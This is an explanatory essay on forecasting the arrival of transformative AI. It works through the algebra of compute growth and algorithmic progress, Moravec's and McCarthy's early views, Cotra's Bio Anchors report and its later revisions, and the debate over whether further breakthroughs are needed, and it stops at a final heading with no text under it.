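# Compute, algorithmic breakthroughs and the forecast date of transformative AI

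## What is the disagreement about compute and breakthroughs?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Forecasts of its arrival usually combine a projection of computing power with an assumption about how fast the methods for using that power improve, and forecasters disagree mostly about the methods. Some assume that methods improve steadily, so that the same number of operations produces more capability each year, and they derive a date from the trend lines. Others think that today's methods lack something essential, and that transformative AI requires an idea nobody has had yet. They may accept every trend line but reject a date derived from it.

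Much of the older literature is about "human-level" AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do whatever intellectual work a person can do. Such a machine would probably be transformative, but a narrower system might be too, so a forecast date for AGI does not directly apply to transformative AI, or vice versa.

### The basic terms

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, large sets of adjustable numbers, and training is the process that adjusts those numbers to fit data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that this process takes. Researchers have found that a network's error falls smoothly as training compute grows, and they call such regularities scaling laws. A common form is

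L(C) = E + a · C^(−b)

where L is the error on data the network has not seen, C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove about 11 per cent of the error above the floor, and the next tenfold increase would remove 11 per cent of the remainder. The formula predicts error and nothing else. It contains no value of L at which a model becomes able to run a laboratory or a company, and a forecaster has to bring that value in from somewhere else.

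Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, points out in a newsletter post on software progress that the name is a little misleading, because better training data also contributes to the fall. Many of the changes behind it are incremental improvements, which make an existing method modestly more efficient. A breakthrough is a new method that makes a capability reachable or changes how fast capability grows with compute.

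Three designs often come up in arguments about which changes count as breakthroughs. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), which dates from the 1990s, reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward, with learned gates that control what it keeps. It can't start a step until it has finished the one before, so training on long texts is slow even on fast chips. A transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, takes in a whole passage of text at once and computes how strongly each item bears on the others. This work is easy to split across thousands of chips, and almost all large language models use some version of the design. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained further, largely by rewarding correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, so that it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released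 the first in 2024, and these models perform better with more compute for answering as well as for training.

### From compute to a date

Let C(t) be the training compute that a leading developer can afford in year t. Let A(t) be algorithmic efficiency, which equals 1 in some reference year and 10 once methods need a tenth of the compute. Let R be the training compute that would produce transformative AI with the reference year's methods. The forecast date is then the first year in which

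C(t) × A(t) ≥ R

Researchers call the left-hand side effective compute. If C grows by a factor g each year and A by a factor h, and the starting value is C₀, the wait in years is

T = log(R / C₀) / (log g + log h)

Suppose, for illustration, that R is a million times C₀ and that compute grows fourfold a year. With no algorithmic progress, the wait is ten years. If methods also improve threefold a year, the wait falls to five and a half years, and if they improve tenfold a year, it falls to less than four. The wait depends on the logarithm of R, so it is not very sensitive to errors in R. In the threefold case, a requirement ten times higher adds only about eleven months.

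All of this treats algorithms as a multiplier. They can also enter as a condition. Suppose that present methods level off below the threshold for transformative AI, however much compute developers feed them. R is then infinite for those methods, and growth in C never closes the gap. The date becomes

D = max(B, T′)

where B is the year in which somebody finds the missing method and T′ is the year in which developers can afford enough compute to use it. Cheaper chips bring T′ forward. They do nothing for B, except in so far as researchers find new methods by running experiments that themselves need compute.

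People rarely mean "however much compute" literally. A developer with no new ideas could in principle rerun evolution by brute force. According to Epoch AI's review of forecasting models, the highest requirement in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report is about 10^52 FLOP, for a path of this sort. No foreseeable budget would buy that much compute. An idea that made the requirement affordable would be a multiplier in the algebra but a necessary condition in practice. Which of the two an idea counts as therefore depends partly on how much compute one thinks the world will ever have.

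### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who say that "algorithms matter more than compute" may mean any of three things.

They may mean that the rate of algorithmic progress strongly affects the date. The formula for T already implies this for any sizeable h, and it can be true even if progress consists entirely of small, routine monthly improvements.

They may mean that progress comes in rare breakthroughs. This concerns the shape of A(t) rather than its average slope. With the same millionfold gap and fourfold annual compute growth, suppose methods improve by a factor of about 59,000 over ten years, an average of threefold a year. If the improvement is smooth, the wait is five and a half years. If it comes in a single jump at the very start, the wait is about two years. If the jump comes only in the tenth year, the wait is about ten years, because compute alone closes the gap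 by then. Lumpy progress can therefore greatly widen the range of plausible dates without changing the average rate.

Or they may mean that a breakthrough is still required. This is a claim about R under present methods, and the history of A(t) cannot show whether it is true. Algorithms could have improved smoothly for fifty years through methods that cannot produce transformative AI. It is also possible that every large gain so far came from a breakthrough and that the last one needed is already in use.

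People often cite evidence for one of these claims in support of another. The replacement of LSTMs by transformers supports the view that progress is lumpy, but it does not show that another replacement has to happen. The opposite mistake is to infer from measured efficiency gains that no breakthrough is needed. One common way to measure these gains, as Epoch AI describes it, is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less training compute, and calculate the slope of the trend. This works only for levels that some model has already reached. A steep slope shows that the compute needed to reach those levels is falling quickly, but not whether the same kind of progress will lead to capabilities that no model has reached.

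Most of the argument is between two views. On the scaling view, present methods will reach transformative AI with more compute, more data and incremental improvements. On the new-paradigm view, transformative AI requires at least one further method, as different from today's as the transformer was from what came before it. Either view is compatible with any estimate of how fast A(t) has grown.

### Dating intelligence from hardware

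People were already arguing in the early 1970s about whether AI needed more computing power or better theory. Hans Moravec, then a graduate student at Stanford and later a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was trying to make a computer see with two cameras. His machine ran about a million instructions a second, which was too slow for even basic stereo vision in real time, and he concluded that AI lacked computing power. His adviser, John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that what AI lacked was theory. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that McCarthy jokingly put the shortfall at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

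Moravec estimated when computers would have enough processing power to match the human brain. His later method started from the retina, the nervous tissue whose computations he thought he understood best. The retina detects edges and motion in about a million small regions of the image, roughly ten times a second in each. An efficient vision program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, which comes to a billion instructions a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuitry, so in his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec put the whole brain at about 100 trillion instructions a second. He then extended the price trend of computers to estimate when a machine that fast would become affordable.

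His own account of how the estimates changed over a quarter of a century allows a comparison:

| Period | Brain estimate (operations a second) | Machine he had in mind | When it would be fast enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | An Apollo-scale national project | In about ten years |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

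Moravec's forecast date shifted most, from the 1980s to the 2020s, when he stopped expecting any government to pay for the machine and waited for ordinary buyers instead. This shift had little to do with his estimate of the brain's computing power. His 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, put the hardware gap at a factor of one million and suggested that electronics could close it in ten years, and that human equivalence might follow by the next decade. Between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, his estimate for the brain rose tenfold, but his date for the hardware hardly moved, partly because the price of computing had fallen faster than he expected.

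In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would have the speed necessary for human-level AI by 2010. He expected machines that actually match people to come later, "within forty years" according to the publisher's description, or by about 2028. In 1999 he expected a freely moving robot with human intellectual abilities by 2040. His forecast for human-level AI therefore slipped by about twelve years in eleven years, leaving it still about forty years away, while his hardware date stayed roughly the same. Short histories of forecasting often overstate this slip by reporting 2010 as his original date for human-level AI.

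Other writers reasoned similarly. In *Turing's Prophecy*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil treated Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer chip power, as one case of a broader law of accelerating technology. Around 2000, he and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, arrived at dates in the late 2020s. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) compared hardware trends with estimates of the brain's processing power, treated creating the software as a separate matter, and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

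These authors estimated a different quantity from R as modern forecasters use it. Moravec estimated how many operations per second a machine needs to *run* a mind, whereas R is the total number of operations needed to *train* one. A machine running at his figure of 100 trillion operations per second would perform about 10^23 operations in thirty years of experience. To use that total as an estimate of R, a forecaster must make an assumption about algorithms, namely that a machine learns as efficiently as a child.

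### Why software was supposed to keep up

In the formula D = max(B, T′), Moravec assumed that B would never be later than T′. His 1998 paper, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based this on the observation that AI programs tended to improve as fast as researchers' computers did. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson objected that Moravec had drawn this pattern from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, which many AI researchers had avoided because computing speed limited progress there. Those researchers had instead worked on problems they thought were limited by how much the program knew. There was no reason to expect progress on such problems to follow processor speed.

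Moravec answered with a small model in which a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year. The workstation starts at 100 million instructions a second, human performance takes a million times that, and the price of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with one workstation each reach human performance in year 20, because a million is about twenty doublings. Firing half of them and doubling the computing power of the rest moves the date to year 19. Keeping only ten, each with a $10 million supercomputer, moves it to year 14.

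The model is the equation above with A(t) held constant. Its weak point is Moravec's own proviso that the dates hold *if* the remaining researchers can make all the necessary discoveries in time. He doubted that ten people could. Many contributions depend on luck, he wrote, and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets. Hanson replied that a complete model would have to state how many trials success requires and how the number of trials varies with researchers and machines. That would take a theory of B, which Moravec did not have, though he did argue that B is finite. Evolution, he estimated, produced natural intelligence in no more than about 10^18 survival experiments, and engineers had already covered much of the same ground far faster. This is a reasonable argument that the search will end someday, but it gives no reason to expect that to happen in the year the hardware arrives.

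Moravec wrote in 1999 that if greater computing power does not lead to human abilities, people will find particular animal or human skills that robots still lack after their computers match the whole brain. Such a finding would count against his view. He saw no evidence at the time that some other principle was missing, when, by his estimate, personal computers could compete only with certain insects and not with a goldfish.

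### McCarthy's refusal to give a date

McCarthy was sure that human-level AI would come. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that most AI researchers thought the field still needed "new fundamental ideas", and that for this reason nobody could predict when machines would reach the human level. Some people thought that much faster computers were also necessary, but he thought the computers of the late 1970s were already fast enough "if only we knew how to program them." In his view, then, T′ had already passed, so D was the same as B.

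McCarthy (2004) put it more bluntly in slides for a talk in March 2004. He took up Kurzweil's suggestion that AI performance doubles every two years, asked whether there is a Moore's law for AI, and answered no. His forecast for human-level AI was "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." He also said that more of the same would not be enough, whether that meant another 1,000-fold increase in computer speed, more facts in the hand-built knowledge base CYC, or bigger neural networks.

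If Moravec's history is right, McCarthy was once less reserved. A 2016 review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy quotes Moravec's claim that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Someone can think that progress depends mainly on new ideas and still expect those ideas soon.

McCarthy's best evidence came from games. Chess programs had reached grandmaster level by examining enormous numbers of positions. He took this as a sign of ignorance, because he thought that when a computer needs vast computation to equal a person, its designers don't understand the mechanism the person uses. Go showed this ignorance more plainly, since Go programs were still very bad. He thought a good program would have to divide the board into parts, analyse each one and then work out how they interact. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of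 the strongest players in the world, using large neural networks and a great deal of search. The result partly supports both sides. Faster processors alone had not made the older programs good enough to do this, and AlphaGo depended on methods developed after McCarthy wrote. But nobody had to supply the explicit theory of Go that he thought was missing, and bigger neural networks, which he had dismissed, were a large part of why AlphaGo succeeded.

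McCarthy's reasoning also has a gap, because the need for new ideas does not by itself make prediction impossible. People can assign probabilities to the date of a discovery without knowing the exact day, and even "maybe 5 years, maybe 500" can be converted into probabilities. If the chance is spread evenly over the years from 2009 to 2504, human-level AI has an 18 per cent chance of arriving by 2100. If it is spread evenly over the logarithm of the waiting time, so that 5 to 50 years is as likely as 50 to 500, the chance by 2100 is 64 per cent and the median is 2054. McCarthy meant neither, and the numbers are not evidence about AI, but they show how much a forecast depends on how the probability is spread, which his refusal to forecast leaves open.

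Later forecasters made such choices explicitly, and their results still split along the same lines. Epoch AI's review of forecasting models found that those based on trends in compute and algorithms gave earlier dates, with a median of 2052 for Bio Anchors, while those based on broad historical base rates put the median after 2100. The reviewers explained the long tails with an idea familiar to McCarthy, that they most likely correspond to futures in which transformative AI needs several breakthroughs nobody has yet foreseen.

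## How far does a forecast move when its algorithmic assumption changes?

How far a forecast moves depends on its other inputs, so it helps to follow one forecast in detail. Bio Anchors, with its median of 2052 for transformative AI, suits this well because Cotra wrote down her inputs and later data now exist to compare them with. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she estimated R, the training compute required with the methods of 2020, and projected how fast that requirement would fall and how much compute developers could buy. Epoch AI's visual guide to the report describes it as treating compute as a key bottleneck. Hadshar, in a study with the Forecasting Research Institute, says the report modelled the probability that the required compute would be attainable in a given year. A date for transformative AI needs the further assumption that somebody with enough compute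 also has suitable data and uses both well.

### The six anchors

Nobody has trained a transformative model, so Cotra took her reference points from biology. She put the human brain at about 10^15 operations a second and assumed that a transformative model would run on ten times as many. Three of her six anchors then treat the model as a greatly enlarged neural network of the 2020 kind, with about 3 × 10^14 adjustable numbers, or parameters. Its training compute is

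Training FLOP = F × H × K · P^α

where F is the number of operations for each second of the model's experience and P is the number of parameters. K and α are constants, fitted to experiments, that give the number of training examples a network of that size needs. H is the horizon length, roughly how much experience the model must go through before it finds out whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word finds out almost at once, while one that learns to run a company might wait years. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty, and she split it into short, medium and long ranges with medians of about 32 seconds, nine hours and one year.

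The genome anchor replaces the parameter count with the 750 million bytes of the human genome and keeps a horizon of years. The lifetime anchor starts from the roughly 10^24 operations a brain performs in its first 32 years. She multiplied this by a thousand because machines learn less efficiently than children, then raised the median again because companies could already afford the cheapest training runs in the range and had not produced a transformative model. The evolution anchor counts the computation performed by all animal brains since the first neurons.

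| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight | Time for algorithms to halve it | Most that algorithms could save by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
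| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

These requirements span thirteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but the choice of anchor affects the forecast less than one would expect from that range. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that dropping every anchor except the medium-horizon one barely changes the result, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out.

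### Incremental progress and breakthroughs

The last two columns of the table come from the report's section on algorithms. That section distinguishes incremental progress from breakthroughs that would make an impossible or astronomically expensive training run feasible, and it gives a growth rate only for incremental progress.

The report based that rate mainly on one paper, Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They retrained leading image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 and stopped each one when it matched the accuracy that AlexNet, the best-known network of 2012, had achieved on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required halved about every 16 months, so efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year. The trend is based on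 just six models, all doing the same task.

Other evidence supported the same conclusion. On fixed hardware, the running time of software for mixed integer programming, a type of optimisation problem, had halved about every 13 months for two decades. According to Paul Christiano, one of the report's technical advisers, Katja Grace's 2013 study of six domains suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

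Cotra then slowed these rates to a halving every two to three and a half years, or an improvement of 1.2 to 1.4 times a year. She gives two reasons in the passage that Alexander reprints. Large groups of researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark like ImageNet, but not for a transformative model, because nobody has trained one. Halving the compute for such a model might also require progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. She added that there was "massive room for judgment", and that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of her forecast's other main components.

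The limits in the last column of the table have received less attention than the rates, though they can matter just as much. For the medium-horizon anchor, if the compute requirement halved every two years, it would reach the thousandfold limit in about twenty years. If methods improved threefold a year, it would reach the limit in a little over six. Raising the growth rate without changing the limit therefore moves the forecast much less than it would if there were no limit.

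### How the inputs turned out

In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions of Bio Anchors and its 2023 successor by Tom Davidson with Epoch AI's measurements. According to Alexander, both models had effective compute growing by a factor of about 3.6 a year. It actually grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year, with 3.6 from training compute multiplied by 3.0 from algorithms. The assumed growth in effective compute and the measured growth in training compute are both 3.6 by coincidence.

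The models had assumed algorithmic growth of about 1.3 times a year, so they must have expected training compute to grow about 2.8 times a year. Both assumptions were too low. On a log scale, which is how growth rates enter the waiting time, algorithms account for roughly three quarters of the error. About a third of the algorithmic part comes from Cotra's decision to lower the ImageNet rate, and the rest from the ImageNet rate itself. Alexander argues that the ImageNet rate was low because matching AlexNet had become an easy task, with most of the simple savings already made, and that efficiency improves much faster on tasks near the frontier.

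This check has weaknesses. Cotra was forecasting a decline in the compute needed to train a model that does not exist, while the measured 3.0 describes existing models. Her worry about benchmarks that researchers can directly optimise also applies to the newer figure. Estimates of the current rate vary widely, and Epoch AI thinks the compute needed for a given capability may be falling by a factor of ten or more each year.

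There is much stronger evidence that the forecast's inputs were wrong than that its date was wrong. No one can yet check the date against the outcome. Alexander considers a median in the 2050s no longer plausible, but he is comparing it with the range of current opinion, which he puts between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

### A gap of twelve orders of magnitude

How many years is an error of this size worth? The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10^23 FLOP, and the medium-horizon requirement is 3 × 10^34, a gap of eleven and a half orders of magnitude. Rounding this to twelve and holding the growth rates constant gives these waits:

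| Growth in compute, per year | Growth in algorithmic efficiency, per year | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times | none | 21.6 |
| 3.6 times | 1.3 times | 17.9 |
| 3.6 times | 1.7 times | 15.3 |
| 3.6 times | 3.0 times | 11.7 |
| 3.6 times | 10 times | 7.7 |
| none | 3.0 times | 25.2 |
| none | 1.3 times | 105 |

(The 11.7 uses the combined rate of 10.7. Multiplying the two rounded rates would give 10.8 and a wait of 11.6 years.)

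Replacing the assumed rate of algorithmic progress with the measured one brings the forecast date forward by a little over six years, which shortens the wait by a third. The report gave this input less attention than any other.

A single discovery moves the forecast date much less than raising algorithmic growth from a factor of 1.3 to 3.0 a year. If effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year and everything else continues as before, a method that needs a tenth of the compute brings the date forward by just under one year, because ordinary growth would have supplied the same tenfold gain in that time. A hundredfold reduction brings it forward by about two years. To match the effect of the faster algorithmic growth, a single discovery would have to reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 15,000.

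In models of this type, the sustained rate affects the forecast far more than any one discovery. This result follows from the arithmetic and isn't evidence about how research works. The sustained rate may itself consist of discoveries, in which case a forecaster who assumes threefold growth has already assumed a steady supply of them. The calculation also doesn't cover discoveries that make capability rise faster with compute, since their value grows as developers scale up.

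The one-year figure also depends on rapid growth elsewhere, and a single discovery matters more when that growth is slower. Starting from 2020, the row with 1.3 times a year would put transformative AI in 2038, well before the median from Cotra, whose growth rates slowed over time. According to *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022), she expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, while the price of compute halved every two and a half. Together, those rates make training compute grow about 1.9 times a year after 2025. With algorithmic efficiency doubling every two years, effective compute grows about 2.6 times a year, so a tenfold discovery equals nearly two and a half years of growth.

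In 2022, Alexander shifted the weights among the anchors, cut the maximum share of GDP spent on training from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, assumed slower economic growth and hardware progress, and used roughly the Hernandez and Brown rate for algorithms. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes did little. But faster algorithms bring the date forward, while smaller budgets and slower hardware push it back, so the net change of about thirteen years is a poor measure of how sensitive the model is to each input.

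### Was it really a forecast about hardware?

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Bio Anchors was essentially an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, there will eventually be enough of it for anything, including a simulation of evolution. He added, almost in passing, that the algorithmic forecast deserved even less trust, since it relied on one paper about image classifiers and was the part the report's author had spent the least time on. Alexander disagrees with the main objection, because he thinks cheaper computing was one background assumption among many, but he agrees with the remark about algorithms. He writes that algorithmic progress "turned out to be where all the action was."

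The worked example gives somewhat more support to Nostalgebraist's objection. At 1.3 times a year, algorithms alone would take 105 years to close the gap, and under the report's thousandfold limit they would never close it. With the 2020 inputs, growth in compute therefore accounted for nearly all the progress, although that growth came from larger budgets as well as cheaper chips. At the measured rate of 3.0 times a year, algorithms alone would close the gap in 25 years, by the mid-2040s, provided they can keep improving without more compute. His objection fairly described the model as written, but it lost force because the neglected input, the rate of algorithmic progress, was set far below the measured rate.

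Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident. It gave the requirement R a wide probability distribution but used single fixed values for important variables such as the halving time of compute prices and the rate of algorithmic progress. In the twelve-order example, varying the algorithmic rate alone between 1.3 and 3.0 spreads the wait over six years. Bio Anchors, which gave 10 per cent by 2031, would have given more probability to early dates if it had included this spread. Hobbhahn also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than the report assumed, though he had two more years of data.

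### Davidson's model and the move to 2030

Davidson's 2023 model still compares effective compute with a requirement, but lets AI speed up its own development. As AI systems take over more research tasks, they add to the effort that goes into better chips and algorithms, so the rate of algorithmic progress is partly an output of the model. Each doubling of research input yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so if research input grows 2.4 times a year, algorithms improve about threefold. Alexander credits this feedback with moving the median for AGI from 2053 to 2043. He also says that when Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into the model, it gave 2030.

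Crox's calculation starts from a date of 2040 in Davidson's model for AI that can perform essentially all the work in the economy, a more demanding milestone than many definitions of transformative AI. Changing the growth rates for both compute and algorithms moves that date to late 2034. Lowering the compute requirement from about 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP moves it to 2032 on its own. Both changes together give late 2028. Crox then considered several scenarios, some with slowing growth, which gave dates from 2026 to 2035, with an average of 2030.

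The lower requirement came from a judgement that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 per cent of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's model ties the share of automated tasks to effective compute, so an estimate of the current share determines how much more effective compute is needed. Crox acknowledged that the 2.5 per cent was hard to support with data. He attributes about half of the shift to 2030 to faster growth, and algorithms are only one part of that growth. The claim that one wrong parameter ruined the earlier forecasts is therefore weaker than Alexander's summary suggests.

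Other models in this family also let the user set the rate of algorithmic progress directly. One from Epoch AI has four adjustable parts: investment in training, the price of hardware, algorithmic progress and a compute requirement derived from scaling laws instead of biological anchors. The waiting time still depends on the same sum of growth rates.

### If algorithms need compute to improve

All these figures for the wait treat compute growth and algorithmic progress as independent, so a forecaster can hold one fixed while the other continues. That is doubtful if researchers find better methods by running experiments that need ever more compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use a model in which spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress. They forecast the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR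 of the length of tasks AI agents can complete, based on how long those tasks take a skilled person. Since compute and the time horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the horizon must grow in proportion to compute.

This makes a large difference to how long the twelve-order gap takes to close. Suppose that compute growth falls from 3.6 to 1.9 times a year, which halves it in logarithmic terms. If algorithmic progress keeps its pace, the wait rises from 11.7 years to about 16. If it slows in proportion, the wait doubles to more than 23. If compute is frozen, the gap never closes, whereas the table gives 25 years. Whitfill and colleagues assume that AI cannot improve its own software fast enough to keep accelerating without more hardware, so their model is cautious. But it undermines any neat division of progress between compute and algorithms, including the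 three-quarters figure above. The slowdown they worry about is not yet visible in company spending. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though those totals cover more than training.

### The evolution anchor

The evolution anchor comes closest to a forecast from compute alone. It assumes that human designers have barely improved on natural selection, so that producing intelligence takes about as much computation as evolution did. Neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds. Cotra's report assumes that the average ancestor resembled a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10,000 operations a second, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any moment. Together they performed about 10^25 operations a second, or about 10^41 over the whole period.

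The report's median is 10^41, but secondary accounts differ on this number. Alexander's 2022 article gives 10^41, while his 2026 article gives 10^45. Epoch AI's review of forecasting models lists 10^52 as the highest requirement, which is eleven orders of magnitude above the median, so it can't be the central estimate either.

Even this anchor gives a date in this century only if algorithms improve. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 operations, so 10^41 operations would have cost about 10^24 dollars. If a developer could spend a trillion dollars, the price of compute would still have to fall by a factor of 10^12, which would take about a century if it halved every two and a half years. The full 100,000-fold algorithmic saving that the report allows would shorten the wait to 58 years, giving a date of about 2078.

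The anchor is mainly useful as an upper bound. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, values the method for this, even though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms of it. It is less clear whether the bound holds. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that it may be too low by many orders of magnitude, because it counts the computation done by brains but leaves out the environment that selected them, which a simulation would also have to reproduce. A possible reply is that the training could use simple games played for an enormously long time, so simulating the environment need not take much compute. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, propose a slightly lower figure, 1.79 × 10^40. At recent growth rates, compute would reach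 that figure about nine months sooner than the original one.

Cotra saw reasons why her evolution estimate could be too low or too high. It omits any computation before true neurons, but evolution was also wasteful, with far larger populations than a designer would need and noisy signals of fitness. She also pointed to AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft. Training it used less computation than her estimate for one second of evolution, so if designers were no better than natural selection, it should have been about as capable as a primitive jellyfish. This is good evidence that designed methods can be vastly more efficient than evolution on a particular task, but weaker evidence about general intelligence, which AlphaStar didn't have.

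Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report puts the chance that R exceeds the evolution anchor at 10 per cent. In that case, the model assumes no transformative AI before 2100 and makes no allowance for a breakthrough that might bring it sooner. Cotra could see a case for 25 per cent but not for 50. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected a change of paradigm to make the whole calculation obsolete, would not have accepted this division of the possibilities. Bio Anchors gives almost 80 per cent for transformative AI by 2100. If the 10 per cent share rises to 25 and the other weights shrink in proportion, that probability falls to about 67 per cent. If the share rises to 50 per cent, the probability falls to about 44 and the median moves past 2100, with no change in the growth of compute or algorithms.

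## Are further breakthroughs needed for transformative AI?

Bio Anchors gave a 10 per cent chance that present methods would need more compute than evolution used. Some people who build AI systems would put the chance that present methods fall short close to zero, and others close to one. They also draw different conclusions about the date. A breakthrough makes the forecast date earlier if it is an alternative route to transformative AI, and later if it is required.

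### The case that present methods are enough

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, holds the scaling view. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Kantrowitz quotes him on how far text models can go: "it is going to go to AGI." Brockman was explaining why OpenAI had dropped video generation to save its compute for other products, so he was defending a company decision as well as making a prediction. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has argued for years for what he calls the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, which holds that a developer doesn't need a clever method if it has enough compute, enough varied data and a training objective that keeps working at scale.

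*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates the fuller argument into two claims. (Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and researchers directed, checked and revised it.) The first claim is that scaling laws will continue to hold. They have held across several orders of magnitude, and supporters see no principled reason why they should fail at any particular scale. The second is that whatever scaling delivers will be enough for transformative AI. Supporters point to breadth, since the same method produced systems that write code, do mathematics and answer medical questions.

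The argument depends more on this second part, but there is less evidence for it, since scaling laws predict a model's error and not what it can do. The first part also faces a known risk. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the public stock of good human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Supporters of the scaling view expect synthetic data and better training techniques to make up the shortfall, but nobody yet knows whether they can do so fully.

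### What the other side thinks is missing

Ilya Sutskever helped build AlexNet, co-founded OpenAI, and left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In a November 2025 interview with Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and he thought an age of research had returned. He said another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference, but he did not believe it would transform everything.

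He argues that models generalise far worse than people. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for only 100 hours, also does very well, and will probably have the better career. Today's models are like an extreme version of the first student. That could explain why a model can pass very hard tests yet introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

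Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement. But people also learn mathematics and programming from few examples, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, so he infers that the brain has a better way of learning. This is a good argument that a better method exists, but a weaker one that transformative AI needs it, because a machine that learns badly from enormous amounts of practice might still do most of the same work. Sutskever also allows that neurons may compute more than people think, which would make the method harder to copy.

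Sutskever distinguishes ideas that would help from better generalisation, which he considers fundamental. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how well an attempt is going before the final result is in, so a model can learn that an approach was bad without following it to the end. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he thinks a model can learn the same things without one, only more slowly. Value functions would therefore reduce the compute needed for training, whereas better generalisation is closer to a requirement for transformative AI.

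Sutskever also stresses continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills after the main training ends. He imagines a superintelligence as a brilliant fifteen-year-old who knows little but can learn any job. On this view, most of the economic effect would come after the invention, once the system had spent time at work.

Others name different gaps. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks language models lack a model of how the world behaves, and he has proposed a different design that learns by predicting abstract descriptions of what will happen. In September 2026, according to the French technology magazine Alliancy, he was still calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, said in October 2025 that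 AI agents could not yet learn continually or use a computer reliably, and that fixing such problems would take about a decade.

Few people say how many breakthroughs are still missing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said several times in 2025 that AGI would probably need one or two more, though he also thought that scaling alone might be enough.

People who think a new paradigm is needed do not always forecast a distant date. In an October 2024 post that Sarma and colleagues cite, LeCun wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade." Sutskever guessed five to twenty years for a system that learns as well as a person. Karpathy's estimate of a decade points to about 2035. All of these dates are earlier than Cotra's median of 2052, even though her model assumed that present methods would work.

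### What surveys have asked

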